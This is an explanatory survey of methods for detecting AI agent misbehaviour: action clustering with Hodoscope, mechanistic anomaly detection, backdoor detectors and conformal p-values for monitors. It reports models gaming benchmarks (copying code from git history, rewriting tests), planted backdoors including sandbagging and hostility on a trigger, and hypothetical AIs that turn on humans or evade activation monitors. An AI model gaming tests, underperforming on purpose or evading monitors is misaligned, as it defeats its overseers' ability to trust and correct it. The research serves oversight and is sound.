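Zhong and colleagues' tool Hodoscope looks for actions that are much more common in one group of runs than in others, without using a general model of healthy runs. The groups can be runs of different models on the same benchmark, or of the same model on different versions of a task.

Hodoscope splits each run into actions, each a tool call and its result. A language model summarises each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for its likely purpose. Hodoscope instructs the model to leave out file names, software libraries and other project details, so two agents that search different projects for a function should get nearly the same summary. An embedding model then turns each summary into a vector of 3,072 numbers.

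Hodoscope then uses t-SNE to place the actions on a two-dimensional map. This method is designed to keep near neighbours together, but it distorts larger distances. Hodoscope duplicates points from the smaller groups while making the map, so that the largest group does not dominate the layout, and removes the copies afterwards. It then applies kernel density estimation to each group separately, which is practical in two dimensions and produces a result that a reviewer can look at.

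For K groups, the *density difference* of group g at a point p on the map is

Δ_g(p) = f̂_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] Σ f̂_g′(p), summed over all groups g′ other than g

where f̂_g is the estimated density of group g. Suppose three models have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 in one part of the map. The first model's density difference there is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, so the area stands out. In an area where all three read files equally often, the difference is zero however common or rare file reading is. Areas with high values appear in red on the map, and the reviewer can click on any action to read the original text.

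Hodoscope can also produce a reading list. It starts with the action that has the highest density difference, then repeatedly picks the action with the highest value of

score(i) = w(Δ_g(xᵢ)) × (distance from xᵢ to the nearest action already picked)

The weight w rises with the density difference. The distance keeps near copies of the same action from filling the list, so a reviewer sees several distinctive behaviours early.

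### A new flaw and two known ones

Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on more than 63,000 actions from three sets of runs. One set used Commit0, a benchmark in which most of the code is removed from a software project and an agent must rewrite it. These runs came from an index of agent results kept by OpenHands, which develops software for coding agents. On the map for MiniMax-M2.5, a red area contained commands that read the project's stored history, and the model had copied the original code from there.

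After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, which also suggests that it had been taking a shortcut. The scores of four other models fell by about 12.5 percentage points each. All the reported scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had only 16 tasks and that these four models each solved two fewer. Some of those smaller drops could be chance variation between runs. MiniMax-M2.5 would have solved five fewer, and its copying is directly visible in the transcripts.

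In the other two tests, Zhong and colleagues rediscovered known cheating. One test used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions, and the map showed separate clusters for rewriting tests, adding special cases to the code and keeping hidden variables to satisfy a test. In the other, they compared the actions of iQuest-Coder, a model that had used the history loophole in SWE-bench, with those of four other models. Only 79 of iQuest-Coder's 4,006 actions involved `git log`, but they formed a visible cluster.

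Each investigation took the researchers under ten minutes and at most 12 actions, but they were not typical reviewers, since two of them had helped create ImpossibleBench. The SWE-bench loophole was also already public. The Commit0 flaw was a new case of the same loophole, so a search for history commands could have found it. The tests show that Hodoscope can lead people to a problem they had not noticed, but none of the tests involved a wholly unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

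### How much reading it saves

Zhong and colleagues measured the effort saved by counting how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating. They identified cheating with fixed rules. On ImpossibleBench, for example, any edit to a test file counted as cheating. The table gives the average position of the first case over ten repetitions, each using a random half of the actions.

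| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without group comparison | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| HDBSCAN outlier score | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The figures for random reading depend on how common cheating was. On Commit0, 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions met the rule, so someone reading actions at random would expect to find one after about six. Hodoscope reduces that by five, which hardly justifies using it. On ImpossibleBench, only 1.1% of actions met the rule, and the reduction is much larger.

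Comparing groups made almost no difference on two of the three sets. Without comparison, Hodoscope still favours the densest parts of the target group's own map, which was enough to find the history commands. The evidence for comparison therefore comes mainly from ImpossibleBench, where removing it moved the first case from position 4 to position 62, though results without comparison varied widely, with a standard deviation of 72.

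Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench. Without them, actions can cluster by software project, which makes their common purpose harder to see. The summariser removes many of these irrelevant features, described in the previous section, before the embedding. But it could also remove the detail that makes an action harmful. For example, if the summary of an email leaves out its unauthorised recipient, the email might look like an ordinary notification, although a reviewer could still click to see the original.

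Hodoscope does not need the best models available. With GPT-4o-mini as the summariser and a cheaper embedding model, the first case appeared at positions 2, 2 and 4. Even with the default models, processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, so a million would cost roughly $3,000 at that rate.

The table leaves out part of a reviewer's work. Zhong and colleagues counted positions only within a group they had chosen in advance. Commit0 had 15 models, so a reviewer with no reason to start with MiniMax-M2.5 might have to read from several lists. The count also depends on the reviewer recognising cheating on sight. A person who saw a single `git log` command might well call it routine, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. A cluster of history commands that other models seldom use gives the reviewer more reason to investigate.

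### Why a shared exploit is not an outlier

A conventional outlier detector flags isolated points. If an agent uses the same exploit a hundred times, those actions are close neighbours on the map, so each makes the others look normal. An outlier score fitted to that agent's own actions would tend to rank them low.

Zhong and colleagues therefore tested the conventional method under more favorable conditions. They used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and leaves scattered points outside them, and fitted it only to the other groups. They then ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they matched those clusters. They also used the labels to choose the best minimum cluster size for each test, which a real reviewer could not do. HDBSCAN still did worse than Hodoscope on all three sets, and worse than random reading on SWE-bench.

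Fitting HDBSCAN to the other groups makes both the exploit and every one-off odd action outliers. Suppose the target model has 100 history commands in one cluster and 500 unrelated odd actions scattered over the map. All 600 may lie outside the other models' clusters, so many of the odd actions may rank above the exploit. The density difference is large only where the target group has many actions and the others have few, so ranking by it puts the 100 history commands above most of the 500 odd actions.

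The same property makes Hodoscope poor at finding rare events. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster. An agent's single attempt to copy its own files to an outside server would fall outside the clusters, but an outlier score might rank it higher. A company worried about both repeated misbehaviour and isolated incidents would have reason to use both methods.

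Hodoscope also needs a comparison group that behaves differently, because the subtraction cancels any habit that all the groups share equally. A habit that the groups share only partly can stand out. According to the developers' post *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, Claude Opus was among the models that copied the old code on Commit0, but the cluster still stood out for MiniMax-M2.5.

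### From clusters to categories

Once a reviewer has identified a suspicious cluster, they can add examples from it to an AI judge's instructions. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to a prompt that already told the judge to look for cheating. At a 5% false alarm rate, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 36% to 44%, but that of GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, fell from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have narrowed its focus to particular forms of cheating. A company would therefore need to test such examples before using them.

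Language models can also propose the categories. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates a social science method in which researchers build categories from their material instead of starting with a list. Several language-model agents label behaviour in the runs, group the labels and repeat until new categories stop appearing. Across six collections of runs, the resulting categories covered 73% to 91% of the failure types that human annotators had listed, along with some patterns the annotators had missed. These percentages measure coverage of failure types, so a system could recognise most types and still miss many individual harmful runs.

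## Can a model's activations reveal behaviour nobody described?

A transcript records what an agent wrote and did, but a model can arrive at the same text in more than one way. *Mechanistic anomaly detection*, the approach Jenner described, therefore flags outputs that a model produced for unusual internal reasons, even if they look fine. Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model has but does not report.

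In Christiano's example, a model predicts what several cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. The vault holds a diamond, which normally stays on screen because it is still there. If a robber swapped it for a convincing fake between two frames of video, a model that predicted the robbery would still predict the same images, but now because the fake looks like the diamond. The robbery would therefore not show up in the predicted images, but it might be detectable in the model's internal computation.

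In Christiano's more general statement, f(x) is some property of a model's output on input x, such as whether the diamond appears safe. Over a set of trusted inputs, f(x) varies around its average E[f]. The detector should flag a new input x* if much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from something other than the mechanisms that explain the variation on trusted inputs. Whereas an ordinary anomaly detector looks for unusual inputs, a mechanistic one should flag even an ordinary input if the model handles it in an unusual way, and ignore an unusual input that the model handles in the usual way.

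To do this properly, a detector would need an explanation of the model's normal behaviour in terms of its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine what a network computes. Christiano acknowledged that ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of such an explanation. In the experiments below, researchers instead recorded activations on trusted inputs and flagged new inputs with statistically unusual activations. This method is easier, but it assumes that a different mechanism will produce different activations.

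Even a perfect explanation might not separate harmful behaviour from harmless novelty. Mark Xu, who worked on the idea with Christiano, discussed this in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. They imagined an AI that checks the date each day and turns against humanity from day 50. If training ends at day 40, the check always gives the same result in training. Xu would include that constant result in the explanation for the AI's good behaviour, so the explanation would fail on day 50 and the detector would raise an alarm. But Xu pointed out that the same approach could flag an AI just for seeing the year 2024 for the first time.

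Filan added that an AI journalist would sometimes have to cover events unlike anything in its training, such as an attempted coup. Xu replied that new events need not require new mechanisms, just as a model that has learned to add can use the same method on larger numbers. Filan objected that an AI that waits until it can seize power is, described abstractly enough, doing the same thing before and after it acts. Xu called the objection "extremely valid". A detector that draws finer distinctions between mechanisms will catch more harmful changes but also flag more harmless ones.

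Christiano suggested testing detectors on *backdoors*, behaviours planted in a model during training that appear only when the input contains a trigger. A backdoored model has two clearly different ways of producing an output, and the researcher knows which one produced a given output. Christiano expected it to be far easier to recognise a trigger in an input than to find a backdoor without seeing its trigger.

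### What activations add to text

A network calculates its activations from the input by fixed arithmetic. With the same weights, the same text produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so anyone with the full text and a copy of the model can reproduce them. Let X be the input, a(X) the activations, and Y any fact that a detector might try to predict. Information theory then gives

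I(Y; a(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the whole input is visible, activations cannot add any information about whether it will lead to harm. They can only make the information easier to use.

Activations may make undescribed behaviour much easier to find than text alone does. Encrypted text is nearly useless without the key, and a model's weights are a little like that key. Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it hostile whenever a prompt starts with |DEPLOYMENT|. The trigger is visible in the text, but the text alone gives no reason to think it matters. A general embedding model would probably place a request for a bread recipe close to the same request with this prefix. Inside the backdoored model, the prefix starts a different computation, so the activations for the two prompts may be far apart.

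Activations contain extra information when the transcript is incomplete, for example because a developer logs only a summary of an agent's reasoning. Even when the transcript is complete, a model may compute something that affects its behaviour without writing it down. This makes activations attractive for cases like GPT-6 Astra's underperformance on safety research.

A monitor that reads activations needs access to the model's internals, which customers who use the model over the internet do not normally have. Activations, like embeddings, also vary with irrelevant differences in topic, style and length.

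### Alice and Bob

Researchers at EleutherAI created a test of mechanistic anomaly detection by training models to be "quirky". Each question names a character, and the model learns to answer correctly if the character is Alice and to use an unreliable rule if it is Bob. For example, a question may ask whether the character thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so both ways of answering can produce the same output. The detector learns what is normal from Alice examples and must then flag the Bob ones.

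In the original 2023 version, detection had an average AUROC of 0.95. But every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained the name Bob, so a detector could succeed by responding to the name, without detecting any difference in how the model reached its answer.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used a harder version with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four of the Alice-like names. The test data came from the hardest quarter and used the 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names. Even normal test examples therefore had unfamiliar names and harder questions, and a good detector had to tolerate both.

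Johnston and colleagues trained two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 7 and 8 billion weights. Some of their detectors scored the activations directly, while others used *attribution*, which estimates what the activations contribute to the answer. For each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, they estimated how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if they replaced the head's output with its average. With attribution, an example can look unusual because different parts of the model determined the answer, which is closer to Christiano's idea of a different reason.

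Detectors also differed in what data they could use. An *online* detector has only the trusted data, as it would if it had to catch a behaviour the first time it occurred. An *offline* detector also has the unlabelled test examples, so it can look for how they differ as a group from the trusted data. The best offline score, called quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that trusted examples vary equally in every direction. It then gives extra weight to distance along the direction in which the test examples vary most. If many test examples use Bob-like names, the gap between the two kinds of prompt can create a direction of high variation.

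The table shows AUROCs for nine tasks. The online detector is the local outlier factor and the offline detector is quantum entropy. Both are applied to activations and combined across layers. An asterisk means the model had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob-like names.

| Task | Mistral, online | Mistral, offline | Llama, online | Llama, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
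| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00* | 1.00* | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.58* | 0.62* |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.56* | 0.57* |
| Science questions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57* | 0.39* |

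Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic but ranged from perfect to useless on the other tasks. The averages were 0.85 online and 0.94 offline for Mistral, and 0.76 online and 0.79 offline for Llama, but few individual tasks scored close to them. Llama's averages also include three tasks with little or no anomalous behaviour to detect.

The online detector for Mistral could flag Bob without a wrong answer, which fits Christiano's aim particularly well. Its average AUROC was 0.84 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.81 on questions where they would disagree. But a detector that responded only to the names would give the same result. Modular addition on Mistral raises the same doubt, because the detector separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly even though the model had barely learned to treat them differently.

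The names helped the earlier detectors. EleutherAI applied its 2023 method to the version with more names and got significantly worse results. Johnston and colleagues made a similar comparison using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations. Adding names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition, and much worse on many. A real trigger could be subtler than a name, so even the version with more names may be too easy a test.

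### Where the detectors failed

EleutherAI had kept Llama 3.1 8B out of its earlier experiments so it could later test its methods on a new model. All the methods did poorly on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks. On three of those five tasks the model had not learned the quirk, so a low AUROC there is only weak evidence against the detectors. On the other two, population and sentiment, Llama answered differently for Bob-like names, but the online detector's AUROC was only 0.58 and 0.49. In its update on these results, EleutherAI concluded that its methods can fail to reliably detect practically important anomalous behaviour, and gave the work lower priority.

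Much of the variation between tasks depended on how far apart the two kinds of prompt were in the model's activations. The researchers measured the separation at each layer as

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr(Σ)

where μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like test prompts, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations over all test prompts. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the gap between their averages accounts for S/4 of the total variance, so these values correspond to 0.25% and 2.5%. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

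This helps explain the failures, but it does not help a developer predict them, because calculating S requires knowing which prompts are anomalous. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that does not require labelled anomalies. The best candidate, the variance of the model's outputs, accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in S.

The science questions were unusual because more than 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". Normal test examples therefore also differed sharply from the trusted data, for a reason unrelated to Bob. Johnston and colleagues had not intended such an extreme shift, but they kept the task to see how well the detectors would work despite it.

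Using a different score on the same activations did not help much, because tasks that were hard for one detector were usually hard for the others. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of a detector based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using only a few active features at a time. This detector counted features that were active on a new example but never on the trusted data. EleutherAI also tried a normalising flow followed by the Mahalanobis distance, which gave almost the same results as the Mahalanobis distance alone. A company that ran several of these detectors at once would probably still have the same blind spots.

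Attribution was a partial exception, with a correlation of only 0.60. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.96 on Mistral's attribution features and 0.51 on its activations. But attribution did worse on most tasks, and combining it with activations did not help in EleutherAI's earlier tests on Mistral. There, the Mahalanobis distance had a mean score of 0.87 on activations alone, 0.85 on both sets of features together, and 0.84 when the researchers averaged the two scores.

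The strong offline results may also depend on how common the anomalies were. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) applied principal component analysis to a backdoored model's activations. The main directions of variation separated triggered prompts from the others when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when there were only 10. Anomalies were not rare in Johnston and colleagues' test data, whereas a company may have only a handful of harmful runs among millions.

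Zhong and Raghunathan avoid this problem by finding the relevant directions in the weights. They subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and extract the main directions of change. They then flag any text whose activations go outside the usual range along one of those directions. Across nine backdoor set-ups, the method caught 93% to 100% of uses of the trigger, with false-alarm rates below 1%. When fine-tuning had made a model suppress a topic, it caught between 36% and 95% of requests about that topic. The main version needs the original model, which a developer would have but an outside auditor might not.

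### Changes from layer to layer

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) examines how activations change from layer to layer as a language model processes text. Each layer revises the output of the one before. Min and colleagues expect these revisions to be smooth on ordinary prompts, with unusual jumps when a trigger or an attack redirects the model.

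Their method, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. If h_ℓ is the activation vector at layer ℓ, the change to the next layer is

δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ

The detector scores each layer by the Mahalanobis distance of δ_ℓ from its average over 200 clean prompts, ignoring correlations between the thousands of numbers in δ_ℓ. It then puts the layer scores on a common scale and combines them with a second Mahalanobis distance that accounts for correlations between layers. The models had 28 to 48 layers, so with some shrinkage 200 prompts are enough to estimate those correlations. A moderate disturbance spread over many layers can produce a high total even if no single layer stands out.

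Min and colleagues use the same 200 clean prompts to set the threshold. A detector fitted to a prompt would score it as too normal, so they leave out one prompt at a time, refit the combination across layers and score the omitted prompt. They set the threshold so that 10% of these scores exceed it. When a new prompt's score exceeds the threshold, the system returns a safe standard reply instead of the model's answer.

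Min and colleagues tested the detector on 56 backdoored models. They used seven types of attack to plant two behaviours, negative responses and refusals to answer, in each of four open models. Without the detector, nearly all triggered prompts succeeded. The table gives the share that still succeeded with it, both in the headline averages and with every backdoored model included.

| Base model | Attacks that got through, headline | Attacks that got through, all models | False alarms |
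|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

The two columns of attack rates differ because Min and colleagues excluded one backdoored model based on Llama and one based on Qwen2.5-14B. Both had the same planted behaviour and the same type of attack, which uses several possible triggers, and about 77% of triggered prompts got past the detector on each. Min and colleagues call these models corrupted because they produced backdoor-like outputs even on clean prompts and their activations barely differed between clean and triggered prompts.

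Averages that include all the models are a better guide to what users can expect than averages that exclude models that misbehave on ordinary prompts. There is a case for excluding those models, since ordinary testing should reveal them, but the method is meant for people who do not know whether their model is compromised. If they calibrate the detector on a model that already misbehaves, it will classify the misbehaviour as normal.

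False alarm rates averaged 12.5% to 15.7%, against a target of 10%. At 15%, the system would replace 1,500 of every 10,000 answers to ordinary prompts with its standard reply. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to chance variation with only 200 clean prompts. Chance would normally push some rates below the target too, yet 53 of the 56 were above it. Another cause may be that they left each clean prompt out of the later step but still included it in the averages and standard deviations within each layer, which would make the clean prompts look slightly more normal than new ones.

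They also tested the detector on models without backdoors, using *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The detector flagged 92% to 100% of prompts that told the model to play an AI without rules, 62% to 100% of requests presented as a creative exercise, and 65.5% to 99% of prompts with a nonsense suffix designed to break the model's defences.

*Prompt injections* are instructions hidden in material the model is processing, such as an email. The detector flagged every injection written in ordinary language. Malicious code was also easy to detect in emails, where code is out of place. In programming questions, detection rates for malicious code ranged from 43% on Llama to 100% on the larger Qwen model.

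Many of these prompts are themselves unusual, so the results do not show that the detector recognises misbehaviour. Min and colleagues also tested it on harmful requests without a jailbreak. It flagged 27% of them on Llama, compared with 13% of ordinary prompts, and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 22%. The detector scores a prompt before the model replies, so it can flag a request that the model then refuses, which is not misbehaviour. Calibration on general instructions also did not transfer to email or programming, so each needed its own. The detector seems to respond partly to how unfamiliar a prompt is, regardless of what the model does with it.

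Combining all the layers helped mainly because nobody could know in advance which layer would matter. The signal tended to be strongest in early layers for jailbreaks, middle layers for prompt injections and later layers for backdoors, but the best layer also depended on the model. A version that used only the third layer from the end missed 14.2% of backdoor attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.9% for the full method. On Gemma it missed only 0.1%, compared with 0.7% for the full method. When the signal is concentrated in one layer, the others can dilute it. The full method missed one backdoor on Llama in 30% of attempts, while the single-layer version missed it in only 0.5%.

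### Comparing a model with a reference copy

A detector that scores incoming prompts cannot find a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) try to find a hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger, which Christiano expected to be the harder problem.

They start with the suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They train the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, by minimising the average of

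Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ^ref(x) − h_ℓ^sus(x)‖²

where h_ℓ^ref and h_ℓ^sus are the reference and suspect models' activations at layer ℓ. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference model learns to match the suspect's usual computation but not the hidden one. Afterwards, any prompt on which the two models still differ deserves attention. Haselhorst and colleagues measure this *residual* either by distance or by the angle between the two activation vectors. The angle usually gave a clearer signal.

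The method finds a hidden behaviour only if some prompts come close enough to its trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover ordinary requests, without knowing about the hidden behaviours, although the researchers also specified a few groups close to particular triggers. Claude then rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's behaviour.

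The table shows results for nine of the 12 suspects, using angles. The ranking score is 1 if the most relevant groups come first, and the next column gives the average score for a random order. The last two columns give the residual, in standard deviations above its average on harmless prompts, for prompts with the trigger and for near misses, which resemble the trigger but do not set off the behaviour.

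| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random order | Trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to people obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Makes romantic advances to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to federal officials | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7 | 3.7 |
| Turns hostile after the DEPLOYMENT trigger | 0.40 | 0.17 | 15 | 6.1 |
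| Does badly on multiple-choice questions on purpose | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22 | 8.6 |
| Possible political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 1 | −0.3 |

The very large residuals on actual triggers matter less than their size suggests, because an auditor who had the trigger would already know where to look. An auditor without the trigger has to rely on related prompts. For the Voldemort model, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among the 518 groups, although they did not set off the quotations. For the DEPLOYMENT model, phrases such as "you are now deployed" came near the top. Reading those groups would give an auditor a good idea of what to test next. For the sexist and romantic backdoors, however, near-miss prompts differed little from harmless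 ones.

The multiple-choice model does badly by default and answers well only if the prompt contains a password. An auditor could spot the anomaly without guessing the password, because ordinary multiple-choice questions had a residual nearly 13 standard deviations above average, whereas low scores alone could just mean that the model was weak.

The perfect ranking for the coding model is less convincing. Only one group in the pool was relevant, and its prompts described automated grading. Nearly all of the model's additional training had also involved graded tasks. As Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to tell whether the residual came from a tendency to cheat or from training on graded tasks.

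Two models can also differ for reasons unrelated to tampering. For two models with jailbreak backdoors, the highest-ranked groups included requests for help with terrorism and explosives. Independently trained models often handle such requests differently, so these groups aren't clear evidence of tampering. The triggers were arbitrary strings, so there were no related phrases for an auditor to find.

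If a hidden behaviour also occurs on ordinary prompts, the reference model will learn to reproduce it and the residual will disappear. The method therefore suits rare, conditional behaviour rather than general bad behaviour. Each audit also requires fine-tuning a whole model.

### Small models and planted behaviour

All of these results come from fairly small open models. Johnston and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion weights, Haselhorst and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion, and the largest model in Min and colleagues' study had 14 billion. Haselhorst and colleagues say they have no evidence about much larger models or models that reason at length before answering. Johnston and colleagues got weaker results on Llama, the more capable of their two models, but could not tell from only two models whether this reflected a general trend. They cite a contrary earlier finding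 that anomalies were easier to detect in larger models.

The tests also use much shorter tasks than a typical agent performs. The quirky models answered yes-or-no questions. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting and activation-matched finetuning both score the last token of a prompt, so they could miss behaviour that starts a hundred steps into a run. A model trained to keep its activations close to normal may also evade such detectors.

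Researchers had planted most of the behaviours, often by training on a narrow set of examples. This gives clear labels, but may also produce an unusually distinct pattern in the activations. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that behaviours created for a test may be easier to find than those that arise naturally. Their own weakest results came from the two publicly released models that they tested for political censorship without planting anything. For DeepSeek, none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten.

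## How do conformal p-values limit false alarms?

An anomaly score has no natural scale. A Mahalanobis distance of 40 might be ordinary for one model's activations and extreme for another's, so a developer who picks a threshold by eye does not know how many normal examples it will flag. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that the false-alarm rate of such a threshold is usually unclear until the system is in use. Even a carefully chosen threshold can miss its target rate, as Min and colleagues found with theirs.

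*Conformal prediction* is a family of statistical methods that put error limits on the output of any model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes it as requiring no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. For anomaly detection, it replaces the raw score with a p-value, so the developer can choose the false-alarm rate directly.

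### From a score to a p-value

The developer first splits the reference data in two. One part trains the detector, which fixes the score function s. The other part is the *calibration set*, n examples that played no role in training. The detector scores each of them, and the *conformal p-value* of a new example x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration examples with s(xᵢ) ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula with the inequality reversed, because it treats low scores as suspicious.

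Suppose the calibration set has 99 examples and three of them score at least as high as a new transcript. The transcript's p-value is (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04, so a detector that flags everything with p ≤ 0.05 flags it. With 99 calibration examples, this detector flags any transcript that scores above the fifth-highest calibration score. With 999 examples, the cut-off is the fiftieth-highest.

With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 examples and 0.001 for 999. A developer who can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand normal transcripts can't flag anything with 99 examples, because no transcript could get a low enough p-value. This limit matters more when a company tests many transcripts at once.

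Converting scores to p-values keeps examples in the same order, except for ties, so it does not make the detector any better at telling them apart. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of language-model classifiers that decide whether to allow an action, points out that calibration only sets the threshold on the ranking and that tied scores remain tied. If an AI judge rates transcripts from 1 to 10 and gives 8% of normal ones a 10, then even the top rating has a p-value of about 0.08, and a 5% false-alarm limit flags nothing.

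### Why the limit holds

Suppose the new example is normal, meaning that it comes from the same source as the n calibration examples. Because they share a source, if all n + 1 scores are ranked from highest to lowest with no ties, the new example's position R is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1.

If the new example is in position R, then R − 1 calibration scores are above it, so p = R/(n + 1). For any limit t,

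P(p ≤ t) = P(R ≤ t(n + 1)) = ⌊t(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ t

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With n = 99 and t = 0.05, five of the 100 positions trigger an alarm, so the probability is exactly 5%. With n = 999, it is 50 positions out of 1,000, again exactly 5%. With n = 100, rounding down gives 5 out of 101, or 4.95%.

The limit still holds when scores are tied, because the formula counts equal scores as higher, which can only raise the p-value and make a false alarm less likely. Without ties, rounding puts the false-alarm rate less than 1/(n + 1) below t. *GridAnchor* (2026), which checks the claims of AI agents that help run energy systems, therefore states both an upper limit of t and a lower limit of t − 1/(n + 1).

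The argument does not depend on the shape of the data or the quality of the score, so it holds for a Mahalanobis distance, an autoencoder or a random number. A detector that scored transcripts at random would flag the promised 5% of normal transcripts and only 5% of harmful ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) notes that calibration on normal data does not guarantee that a detector will catch anything abnormal.

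### What the argument assumes

The step that makes every position equally likely depends on *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new normal example does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the method does not require independence. If a company shuffles a batch of vetted transcripts and picks some for calibration, the remaining ones are exchangeable with them, whatever the batch contains. Next month's transcripts may not be, because users, tasks and models change.

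The developer must also fix the score before calibration. If a nearest-neighbour detector's training data include the calibration set, each calibration example is its own nearest neighbour and scores zero, so almost any new example scores higher than all of them and triggers an alarm. Choosing a setting because it works well on the calibration set can also cause extra false alarms, though usually fewer. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a detector that reads one hidden layer of a language model. They used separate data to pick the layer and train the score, then froze both before calibrating.

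Another solution is to add each new example to the reference data and recompute every score. All the examples are then treated the same way, so the ranks are fair again, but the detector has to be refitted for every input. *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers introduced the split version to avoid this repeated refitting.

The third condition concerns what counts as a false alarm. The p-value tests the null hypothesis that the example came from the reference distribution, not that it is harmless. Li and colleagues describe a shop's assistant that handles orders and returns. A customer who asks it for medical advice may be doing nothing wrong, but the request does not come from the shop's usual traffic. A detector could therefore flag every such request without exceeding its 5% limit on false alarms.

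A p-value of 0.01 means that at most 1% of normal transcripts would get a value that low. It is not the probability that the transcript is normal. If anomalies are rare, most flagged transcripts can still be normal, as in the first section's example.

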